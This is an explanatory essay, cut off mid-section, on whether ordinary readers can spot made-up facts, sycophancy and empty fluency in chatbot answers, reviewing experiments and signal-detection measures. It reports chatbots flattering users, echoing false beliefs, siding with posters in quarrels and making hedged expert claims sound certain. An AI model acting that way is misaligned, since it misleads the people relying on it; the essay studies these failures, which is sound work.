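# Can ordinary users tell made-up facts, flattery and empty fluency apart in AI text?

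## What are these three failures, and what can a text show about them?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which developers train to predict the next word in huge collections of text and then adjust to produce answers people like. People use chatbots to look things up, get advice and draft documents. Their prose is nearly always fluent, but it can fail the reader in at least three ways. Confabulation is a fluent factual claim that is false or unsupported but presented as known. Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Empty fluency is well-formed text that gives the reader little relevant or specific information. Most people who encounter these failures are lay readers, who have no special training in the text's subject or in evaluating AI output.

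Suppose someone has boiled some eggs, writes that they think boiled eggs keep for a month in the fridge, and asks how long the eggs will really last. The usual food-safety advice is one week. Here are four possible replies:

| Reply | Kind |
|---|---|
| "About a week, peeled or not. After that, throw them out." | Sound |
| "Three weeks, because boiling seals the pores in the shell." | Confabulated |
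| "You're right, a month is fine. You clearly know your way around a kitchen." | Sycophantic |
| "How long eggs keep depends on a number of factors, and safe storage always matters." | Empty |

All four are grammatical and sound confident. To sort them, a reader needs information from outside the text: a fact about eggs, some idea of what the chatbot would have told a user with a different opinion, and a sense of what the person asking needed to know.

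### Confabulation and the world

The three-weeks reply is bad because it gets the facts about eggs wrong. It gives a number and a reason, as a good answer would, so a reader who knows nothing about eggs has no way to spot the error. Some confabulations contradict themselves or clash with common knowledge, but many do not. A confabulation can also be true by luck, as when a chatbot makes up a page reference that happens to be right.

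Many researchers call made-up facts hallucinations, but they disagree on what the word covers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest left room for other outputs, including answers in which the model expresses uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

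Kim and colleagues propose to keep "hallucination" for confident errors and to divide those into two kinds with a test. The tester asks the question again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, but adds no hints. If any version produces the correct answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People say two, though they know it was Noah. If no version does, the error is a confabulation in their narrow sense. That sense follows the clinical one, in which patients with brain damage fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive.

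When two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered trivia questions, 62% of their errors were semantic illusions and 36% were narrow-sense confabulations. After the researchers added an instruction allowing the models to say they did not know, narrow-sense confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The category of an error therefore depends a good deal on which prompts the tester tried.

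Distinguishing semantic illusions from confabulations in the narrow sense helps developers choose a remedy, since a semantic illusion may need only a better prompt. A reader who sees only one reply can't tell them apart, because both look like the same confident falsehood. "Confabulation" in the broad sense therefore covers both. A reply such as "I'm not sure, perhaps two weeks" is not confabulation in either sense, because the reader can see that the answer needs checking.

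### Sycophancy and the user

The month reply is false too, but that is not what makes it sycophantic. What matters is whether the asker's opinion produced it. Would the answer change if the user held the opposite view, with no new evidence? Write a for the answer, q for the question, v for the user's view and v′ for the opposite view. The test compares

P(a | q, v) with P(a | q, v′).

If the two probabilities are equal, the user's view made no difference to that answer. If the first is much larger, and the user gave no evidence for the view, the model is deferring to the user.

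To estimate them, someone could ask a chatbot the egg question twenty times with "I think they keep for a month" and twenty times with "I don't think they keep for a month", starting a new conversation each time. Suppose twelve replies in the first batch and one in the second approve of a month. The estimates are then 0.60 and 0.05. Changing the opinion added eleven approving replies, but the wording of the twelve doesn't show which one would have appeared anyway. An actual user sees only one of the forty replies.

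A single answer, even a correct one, can't show whether a chatbot is sycophantic. If one chatbot tells everybody "about a week" and another repeats whatever the user seems to believe, a user who already believes in a week gets the same answer from both. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) argues that calling a model sycophantic is a causal claim about what the same model would have produced had the user taken another stance. Its score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which for the eggs is log(0.60/0.05), or about 1.08. A score of zero means the nudge had no effect. Scores were mostly positive across six models and three sets of contestable questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero on debate questions, meaning it leaned a little against the user.

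Researchers who can measure a model's internal activity can sometimes detect flattery that readers can't identify from the text. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave models simple sums and factual questions that they could answer correctly when asked neutrally, together with a user's claim that was either right or wrong. Agreeing with a right claim and agreeing with a wrong one can look alike in the output, since the model echoes the user in both cases. But internal activity in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B distinguished the two almost perfectly. How well sycophancy can be detected from text alone varies by model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared classifiers that read a model's internal activity with classifiers that read only its text. The classifiers using internal activity did 15.2% better on a version of Llama, while those using text did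 8.7% better on Falcon-H1R.

Tests need to repeat each question because models answer with some randomness. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that gives way to the user on 20% of tries will still hold its ground in its single most likely answer, so a test that looks only at that answer records no caving. The study therefore drew twenty answers per question. It also showed how easily a comparison goes wrong when the two prompts differ in more than the thing under test. The SycEval benchmark had reported that models give way more often to an objection that comes before their answer than to one that comes after. In its milder versions, however, only the early objection named a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5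 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five set-ups. The models were small open ones, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to commercial chatbots, but the flaw in the prompts would affect tests of any model.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran an opposite-view test using quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one pair, a fifteen-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about the same evening from her side. The model was told to answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", and a pair counted as sycophantic if it answered "not at fault" to both people. Over about 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 82.3% of the time through the programming interface that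 developers use and 43.0% of the time on the consumer website. ChatGPT-5.3, by contrast, was 24.2 points more sycophantic on the website. A teenager who reads "not at fault" has no sign that the mother would get the same verdict. The measure is rough because a model that thought nobody was to blame would also have to clear both sides, and because retelling a quarrel from the other side can change which facts come up.

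Deference also comes in degrees. A chatbot that doubts a claim may tell a believer that it "could well be true" and a sceptic that it is "unlikely", without ever switching sides. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure this by having other models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each prompt (v) and each response (c) supports a proposition. They then fit a line for each proposition:

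logit(c) = α + β · logit(v),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The intercept α takes up whatever the model tends to think of the proposition, and the slope β shows how far its expressed support moves with the user's. The score is the average slope times 100, so at 20 the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance. Across 349 propositions, scores for the leading models of August 2026 ran from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2 in conversation. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the same two models scored +19 and +70.

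None of these tests depends on tone, which a lay reader is likely to notice first. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) describe a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. Replying "I can understand why you like the poem" and then explaining its flaws is warm but independent, while a curt "I like the poem" is cold but sycophantic. They also had a model rewrite human comments from the same Reddit forum in a more considerate style while still telling the poster that they were in the wrong. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but standard measures of social sycophancy, which count things like validation and softened criticism, rated them as much more sycophantic. If trained measures score courtesy as deference, readers may well confuse the two as well.

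Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, try to distinguish sycophancy from helpfulness with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less accurate or less independent, or withholds a correction the user should have had. Sympathy for a grieving user meets at most the first two. Applying the third takes judgement about the subject, so it is hard for a reader who does not know what a proper correction would have been.

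### When is it reasonable to defer?

The opposite-view test requires that the user bring no new evidence, but people disagree about what counts as evidence. A user's opinion is itself weak evidence, since people are right about many things. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% chance that boiled eggs keep for a month, and that people say "a month" three times as often when it is true as when it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by three, giving 3 to 99, or about 3%. It is therefore reasonable for the model to move from 1% to 3% on the user's word, but moving to 60% would give that word more weight than it deserves as evidence.

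In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of a claim from the effect of who makes it. They ask the model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's prediction, and with the same prediction from the user. Because the prediction is the same in the last two conditions, any extra shift when it comes from the user is due to who is speaking. However, a model that accepted every claim from anyone would show no difference between those two conditions.

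That possibility is close to what Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that deferring to a user's false belief is usually a useful process gone too far, namely in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer based on what the conversation contains. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a statement in favour of a wrong option. The models shifted toward the wrong option whoever made the statement. A bare claim from the user moved them more than one from a neutral third party, but an apparently credible source moved them far more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more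 often. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, which fits poorly with the common view that models agree in order to win approval.

The argument matters for measurement because a model can look honest simply by rejecting most suggestions, good or bad. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, and on half of those questions the suggestion was correct. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that their score has the same weakness. Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. Zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy made the models less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The two behaviors seem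 to depend on some of the same weights, but not all. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only reliable-source examples, roughly a third matched the original set, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection on fresh samples.

Shapira and colleagues judge whether an update is warranted by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. They do not say how much a user's confidence or claimed expertise should count. The opposite-view test gives a clear result for a bare opinion about eggs, but a much less clear one when a user writes "I'm a nurse, and I'm fairly sure the dose is lower", because the user's claimed expertise and confidence might properly change the answer.

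### Emptiness and what the reader needed

The reply about "a number of factors" is true and doesn't flatter the asker, but it tells them nothing new about the eggs. One way to measure this is by how far an answer narrows the possibilities. Suppose the asker thinks a week, two weeks, three weeks and a month are equally likely. "About a week" leaves one of the four, which in information theory is a gain of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The empty reply leaves all four, a gain of 0 bits. The false reply of three weeks also leaves one, so an answer can be highly specific and wrong.

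The same text can be empty for one reader and useful to another. A cook learns nothing from reading that storage matters, but someone about to leave the eggs on the counter does. An "it depends" isn't always empty either. If the answer depends on a fact the user left out, naming that fact narrows the possibilities considerably. A plain "I don't know" rules out nothing about eggs, but the asker learns to look elsewhere. People use the word "slop" for some of this empty text, and also for other complaints about AI text.

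Emptiness shows in the text itself more than made-up facts or flattery do. A reader who knows what they wanted to find out can check what each sentence in an answer rules out, without using a reference book or questioning the chatbot again. But a reader new to a subject may not know what a specific answer would look like.

### Where the failures overlap

"A month is fine" is both sycophantic and confabulated, because it echoes the user and is false. Many benchmarks test this kind of false agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues define agreement with a wrong claim as sycophantic and agreement with a right one as genuine. That makes sense for an experiment on sums, where the researchers know the answer, but it classes the echoing chatbot's "about a week" as genuine agreement.

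Others leave truth out of the definition of sycophancy. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, write that a sycophantic answer may or may not be accurate, and that it is sycophantic because it is geared toward pleasing the user. They divide sycophancy by what the model goes along with: a factual claim, a judgement, or a feeling. Only a factual claim can be checked in a reference book. If a user asks for views on a business plan and gets only approval, the answer may contain no false sentence. Atwell and colleagues add an odd case in which a model that normally adjusts too little to evidence ends up nearer the right probability because the user pushed it there. They call this being right for the wrong reason.

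A sycophantic answer can also mislead when every statement in it is true, so checking the statements one at a time would reveal no error. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who shares a belief and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot chooses examples that fit the belief, whereas an unbiased one would draw them from the world as it is. The user treats each example as independent support and grows more confident, though the examples provide no evidence about whether the belief is true. This happens even to a perfectly rational user who has no desire for flattery, provided they assume that the examples are a fair sample.

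Emptiness can also occur together with the other failures. Praise for "such a thoughtful question" is both flattering and uninformative, and a chatbot can avoid disagreeing with a user by saying nothing definite. The three faults are therefore separate, but a single answer can have more than one of them.

### Noticing and naming

Detection is noticing that something is wrong with an answer, and diagnosis is correctly naming the failure. A reader can detect a problem without diagnosing it fully. For example, they may distrust the month reply because the compliment annoys them, but never suspect the number. Diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Looking up the storage time exposes a confabulation, but to find out whether a correct answer only echoed the user's view, the user has to ask again while suggesting the opposite view. If an answer is empty, the user needs to ask a narrower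 question. Diagnosis is also hard to score. Two labels are correct for "a month is fine", so a study that accepts only one will mark a reader wrong for choosing the other.

Detection has a standard way of scoring, but a simple count of bad answers caught is not enough. A reader who calls everything bad catches them all. So researchers need both the hit rate, the share of bad answers called bad, and the false-alarm rate, the share of good answers called bad. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s, combines the two into separate measures of skill and suspicion:

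d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(70%) is about 0.52. In the theory, each answer gives the reader some feeling of wrongness. The strength of that feeling follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2 for good answers and an equally wide one centred on +d′/2 for bad answers. The reader calls an answer bad when the feeling exceeds a cut-off, c. The hit rate is the area under the bad-answer curve above c, so z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c. The false-alarm rate is the area under the good-answer curve above c, so z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the curves' centres, and the criterion, c, is how strong the feeling must be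 before the reader objects.

A hypothetical reader judges 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, sees a warning that chatbots make mistakes, and then judges 200 more. The last row of the table shows what a real gain in skill would look like.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After the warning | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
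| A reader with more skill | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

After the warning, the reader catches ten more bad answers but wrongly rejects ten more good ones, so the total judged correctly stays at 120 out of 200. Discrimination has barely moved, while the criterion has dropped, so the reader now objects on weaker grounds. A study that reported only the rise in bad answers caught, from 60% to 70%, would make the warning look like a success. More suspicion is still sometimes worthwhile, as with a drug dose, where accepting a bad answer may do far more harm than spending a minute checking a good one.

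The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. They also fail at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust those rates slightly. Sycophancy raises a harder problem. If an experimenter counts "about a week" as a good answer from the steady chatbot but a bad one from the echoing chatbot, a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell the two apart. For that pair, d′ is therefore zero for every reader, however careful or expert.

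## How well do ordinary readers spot made-up facts?

Made-up facts are the easiest of the three failures to study, because researchers can check each answer for accuracy before they show it to readers. The readers judge the answers from the text, and the researchers compare those judgments with the facts.

### Large errors and small ones

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) gave readers accurate and false answers to the same questions. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT in 2023, write three answers to each. The first was accurate, and the researchers checked it by hand. They told the model to add subtle fabrications to the second and substantial, noticeable ones to the third. For a question about the Sun's colour seen from space, the accurate answer was white, the minor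 error was "a pale violet hue", and the major error was "a brilliant shade of neon green", supposedly a secret that space agencies guard closely.

In January 2024, 419 American adults from an online panel each read 18 answers, six of each kind, in random order. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a line beside every answer warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

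| | Sound | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Mean accuracy rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Judged inaccurate, no warning | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Judged inaccurate, with warning | 8% | 32% | 57% |
| Liked (both groups) | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Disliked (both groups) | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Shared (both groups) | 15% | 12% | 11% |

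Readers put the three kinds in the right order, but they were generous, rating minor errors above the middle of the scale on average and liking half of them. For major errors, participants' accuracy ratings correlated strongly with their likes (0.71) but only weakly with their shares (0.28).

Readers who got no warning could partly tell false answers from sound ones. They called 25% of answers with minor errors and 48% of those with major errors inaccurate, compared with only 9% of sound answers (they were unsure about another 19% of the sound ones). Readers who couldn't tell true from false at all would have rejected all three kinds at the same rate. Nahar and colleagues describe the 25% and 48% as at or below chance, which would be right if guessing readers called half of all answers inaccurate, but these readers objected much less often than that.

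The group averages give a d′, a measure of discrimination, of roughly 0.70 for minor errors and 1.32 for major ones. Counting every "unsure" as an objection lowers these only to 0.59 and 1.20. So people were well above chance at spotting major errors and modestly above it for minor ones. Their hit rates were low largely because they had to be very suspicious before they called anything inaccurate.

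The warning helped readers catch more of both kinds of error without making them reject more sound answers, and d′ rose to about 0.93 for minor errors and 1.59 for major ones. Perhaps it made people read more carefully. But the gain was small, at 0.16 and 0.26 points on the five-point scale, and the warning had no significant effect on likes or shares. The warning also suited this experiment unusually well, because two-thirds of the answers were false. A user who sees the same warning under hundreds of sound answers may soon stop reading it.

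### Medical answers

Most people have less knowledge to draw on when they judge medical advice than when they judge a claim that the Sun is green. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested medical answers on 300 people in three experiments. The researchers collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, where registered doctors reply, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. Each participant read ten questions with answers taken from a set of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

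In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written the answers. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. If we count "not valid" as a hit for low-accuracy AI answers and a false alarm for high-accuracy ones, the hit rate was 13% and the false-alarm rate 5%, for a d′ of about 0.5. Participants therefore had some sense of which AI answers were better, but they still accepted most of the poor ones. They said they would follow the advice about equally for all three kinds of answer, and average ratings ranged from 3.68 to 4.00 out of 5.

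In the same paper's first experiment, participants did perform at chance when they guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53% of the time. But that task measures whether people can recognise an author, and a reader may fail at it and still notice that an answer is wrong.

The "low-accuracy" label is also weaker evidence of error than it sounds. The group included answers that all four physicians had marked "maybe", and those physicians knew that a machine had written the text. Six other physicians who rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower. Lay readers who thought the AI answers were as valid as the doctors' therefore roughly agreed with the physicians who rated them blind. It is more worrying that lay readers seldom objected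 to answers the first four physicians had doubted.

### What the model knows and what the reader can tell

A language model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, and that probability tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Users normally see only the prose, not the probability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the reader.

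GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. In the first experiment, 122 people read the answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

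The researchers scored readers and models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers scored 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

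AUC can be converted to d′ under the same assumption of two equally wide bell curves. The gap between one random draw from each curve averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. That puts the three experiments on one rough scale:

| Study | What readers had to tell apart | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
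| Nahar and colleagues | Major errors from sound answers, no warning | 1.32 |
| Nahar and colleagues | Minor errors from sound answers, no warning | 0.70 |
| Shekar and colleagues | Low-accuracy from high-accuracy medical answers | 0.52 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Wrong from right exam and trivia answers | 0.32–0.37 |

On this scale, the models' own probabilities score 0.94 to 1.10. The tasks differ too much for close comparison, but discrimination falls as the questions move further from common knowledge. The gap between models and readers in the last row also suggests that the ordinary explanations left out much of what the models could have conveyed.

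Doubting the model did little to help participants answer correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Misleading cues

A reader who doesn't know the facts has to judge by other features of the answer. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, 71% of participants said afterwards that they had judged answers false because the claims were unverifiable, 58% cited logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Looking for these problems would help a reader spot the error in an answer that calls the Sun neon green. It would help less with the minor error about Napoleon, which gave his height as 5 feet 4 inches instead of 5 feet 6.5, because that answer is consistent and fits the popular belief that he was short.

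**Fluency.** In the medical experiment, participants rated how well they understood each answer. The high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.58 out of 5, the low-accuracy ones 4.48 and the doctors' 3.97. Some of the doctors had evidently typed in a hurry, and one misspelled "circulation" as "circulaiton". Smooth prose may help explain why readers preferred the AI answers to the doctors', though the experiment didn't vary fluency on its own. Fluency could hardly have helped them tell good AI answers from poor ones, because they found both about equally easy to understand.

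In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write replies at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was, had about nine words across all the models. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

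**Confident wording.** The same experiment varied whether the model's answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers relied heavily on this wording, even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of whether the answer was right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Confident wording can therefore be a useful cue if it reflects the model's internal probability.

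Language models often change how sure a text sounds, even when asked only to rephrase it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to paraphrase or to rewrite for a newspaper or a patient. The models changed the certainty of the scientific sentences between 38% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had named a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and Qwen3 8B wrote that the disease was the cause.

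Larger models also changed how certain sentences sounded. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the scientific sentences it rewrote as news, and made 32% sound more certain. Repeated paraphrasing could add to the shifts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. An instruction to preserve certainty roughly balanced the upward and downward shifts, but certainty still changed in about 40% of the scientific rewrites.

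Another language model made most of these judgements. As a check on that model, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts and said which sounded more certain. Their agreement was weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. None of them judged whether the claims were true, so the study doesn't measure how well readers spot made-up facts. It does show that wording can be a problem as a guide to truth, because models can remove doubt that an expert expressed and readers differ over how much doubt a sentence expresses.

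Specific names and numbers can make an answer look researched, but a model can add them to an error as easily as to a fact. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system asked about "BVI noise", the sound of helicopter blades cutting through their own wake. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and built a consistent technical explanation on the mistake. Even the experts in that study rarely noticed invented citation details, and one caught an error because it was in the expert's own name. None of the reader experiments covered here varied detail while holding everything else fixed, so its separate effect on lay readers is uncertain.

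**Source labels.** In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested how authorship labels affect readers' judgement of faulty reasoning, which readers can assess without outside facts. In January 2026, 505 Americans used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. People had written all of them with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four authorship labels or none.

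| Label | Mean rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84, so a human label shrank the gap between sound and faulty comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. The label seems to have made people less careful rather than simply more trusting, since greater trust should have raised the scores of sound comments too. Participants who saw a human label, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others and were no less confident in their judgements.

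In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, by contrast, telling people that a doctor had written the answers raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. The effect of a label seems to depend on the material, and neither study shows that calling a text AI-written makes readers better at finding its errors. In *Label Over Logic?*, an "AI" label left ratings of the fallacious comments close to those with no label. People talking to a chatbot already know that an AI wrote the text. The danger is greater when somebody pastes an answer into an email or a forum post under their own name.

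### Picking out the right suggestion

Chatbot users describe a problem, get several suggestions and decide what to do; they rarely grade finished answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

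When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. People using the models were no better than the control group at identifying the course of action.

Some of this loss happened before users had an answer to judge. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, so about half of the people who saw one must have left it off their final list.

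The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would be right 34.0% of the time on average, so users did less than five percentage points better than that. Users could also list conditions that the chatbot had never mentioned, so the comparison doesn't only measure how well they chose among its suggestions. But it gives little sign that they could recognise the better ones.

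The transcripts help explain why. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's reply. When asked to justify a decision, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some details and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, a sensible way to bring in outside information. A few users also steered conversations away from the model's mistakes.

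The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models might produce better questions and fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher scores alone would close the gap, since the models they studied already did well when tested without users.

### When errors become rare and subtle

In these experiments, readers judged facts from models that all date from 2024 or earlier. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows what they can look like in one specialised field. Of 59 cases of false content that experts confirmed, 25 involved a wrong numerical threshold, 14 a change in the logic or strength of a recommendation, and 8 a wrong class or level in the guidelines' grading system. A slightly high cut-off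 is closer to a subtle error, such as getting Napoleon's height wrong by a few inches, than to an obvious one, such as a neon-green Sun. Lay readers missed most subtle errors like these even when a third of the answers contained one.

Rarity causes a separate problem. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) note in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* that people often miss rare but important targets in visual tasks such as airport screening and radiology. They found that people also often miss rare hazards in driving scenes.

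A calculation shows why readers of chatbot answers might follow the same pattern. Suppose 5% of answers contain a minor error, and readers object at the same rates as the unwarned group in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. Out of 1,000 answers, they would object to about 13 of the 50 with errors and 82 of the 950 without. Roughly six in seven objections would be mistaken, so anyone who looked up the facts each time would learn that checking was usually wasted effort.

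Signal detection theory gives the cut-off that keeps the total number of mistakes lowest. If p is the share of bad answers, it is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

When half the answers are bad, the best cut-off, c, is 0. With p at 5%, c rises to about 4.2 for minor errors (d′ = 0.70), and the reader catches far fewer than 1% of them. For major errors (d′ = 1.32), the reader would still catch only about 6%. Accepting nearly every answer is then the best policy for someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. But if missing an error is ten times as bad as objecting to a good answer, the term in square brackets shrinks by a factor of ten, and the best cut-off catches more than a quarter of the minor errors.

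This is a prediction from the theory. None of the experiments above varied how often the answers were wrong, so they can't show how far lay readers' vigilance falls. False or faulty items made up two-thirds of the material in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, more than a third in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, and half in *Label Over Logic?*, which calls for tests with rarer fallacies. A direct test would show different groups the same minor errors, in half the answers for some groups and one in twenty for others.

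Some indirect evidence points the same way. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated case citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The data are self-reported, and careful students may find more fabrications because they check more. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed job applicants' mathematical ability. In Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer one or none. This is a popular retelling, and the task was very different from reading a chatbot's prose.

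Doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it are different things, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups earlier studies by which of these the researchers measured. Checking matters most for subtle errors, but people have to choose which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no display of the model's uncertainty checked wrong answers about as often as right ones.

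## Do users notice when a chatbot is flattering them?

Users who doubt a chatbot's approval can't look it up as they could a fact, and they have to judge it when the opinion or conduct being approved is their own. Researchers have seldom asked people whether individual answers were flattering. They have mostly measured how much people trust a sycophantic chatbot and what people do after talking to it.

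### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, approve of what users have done. The models approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

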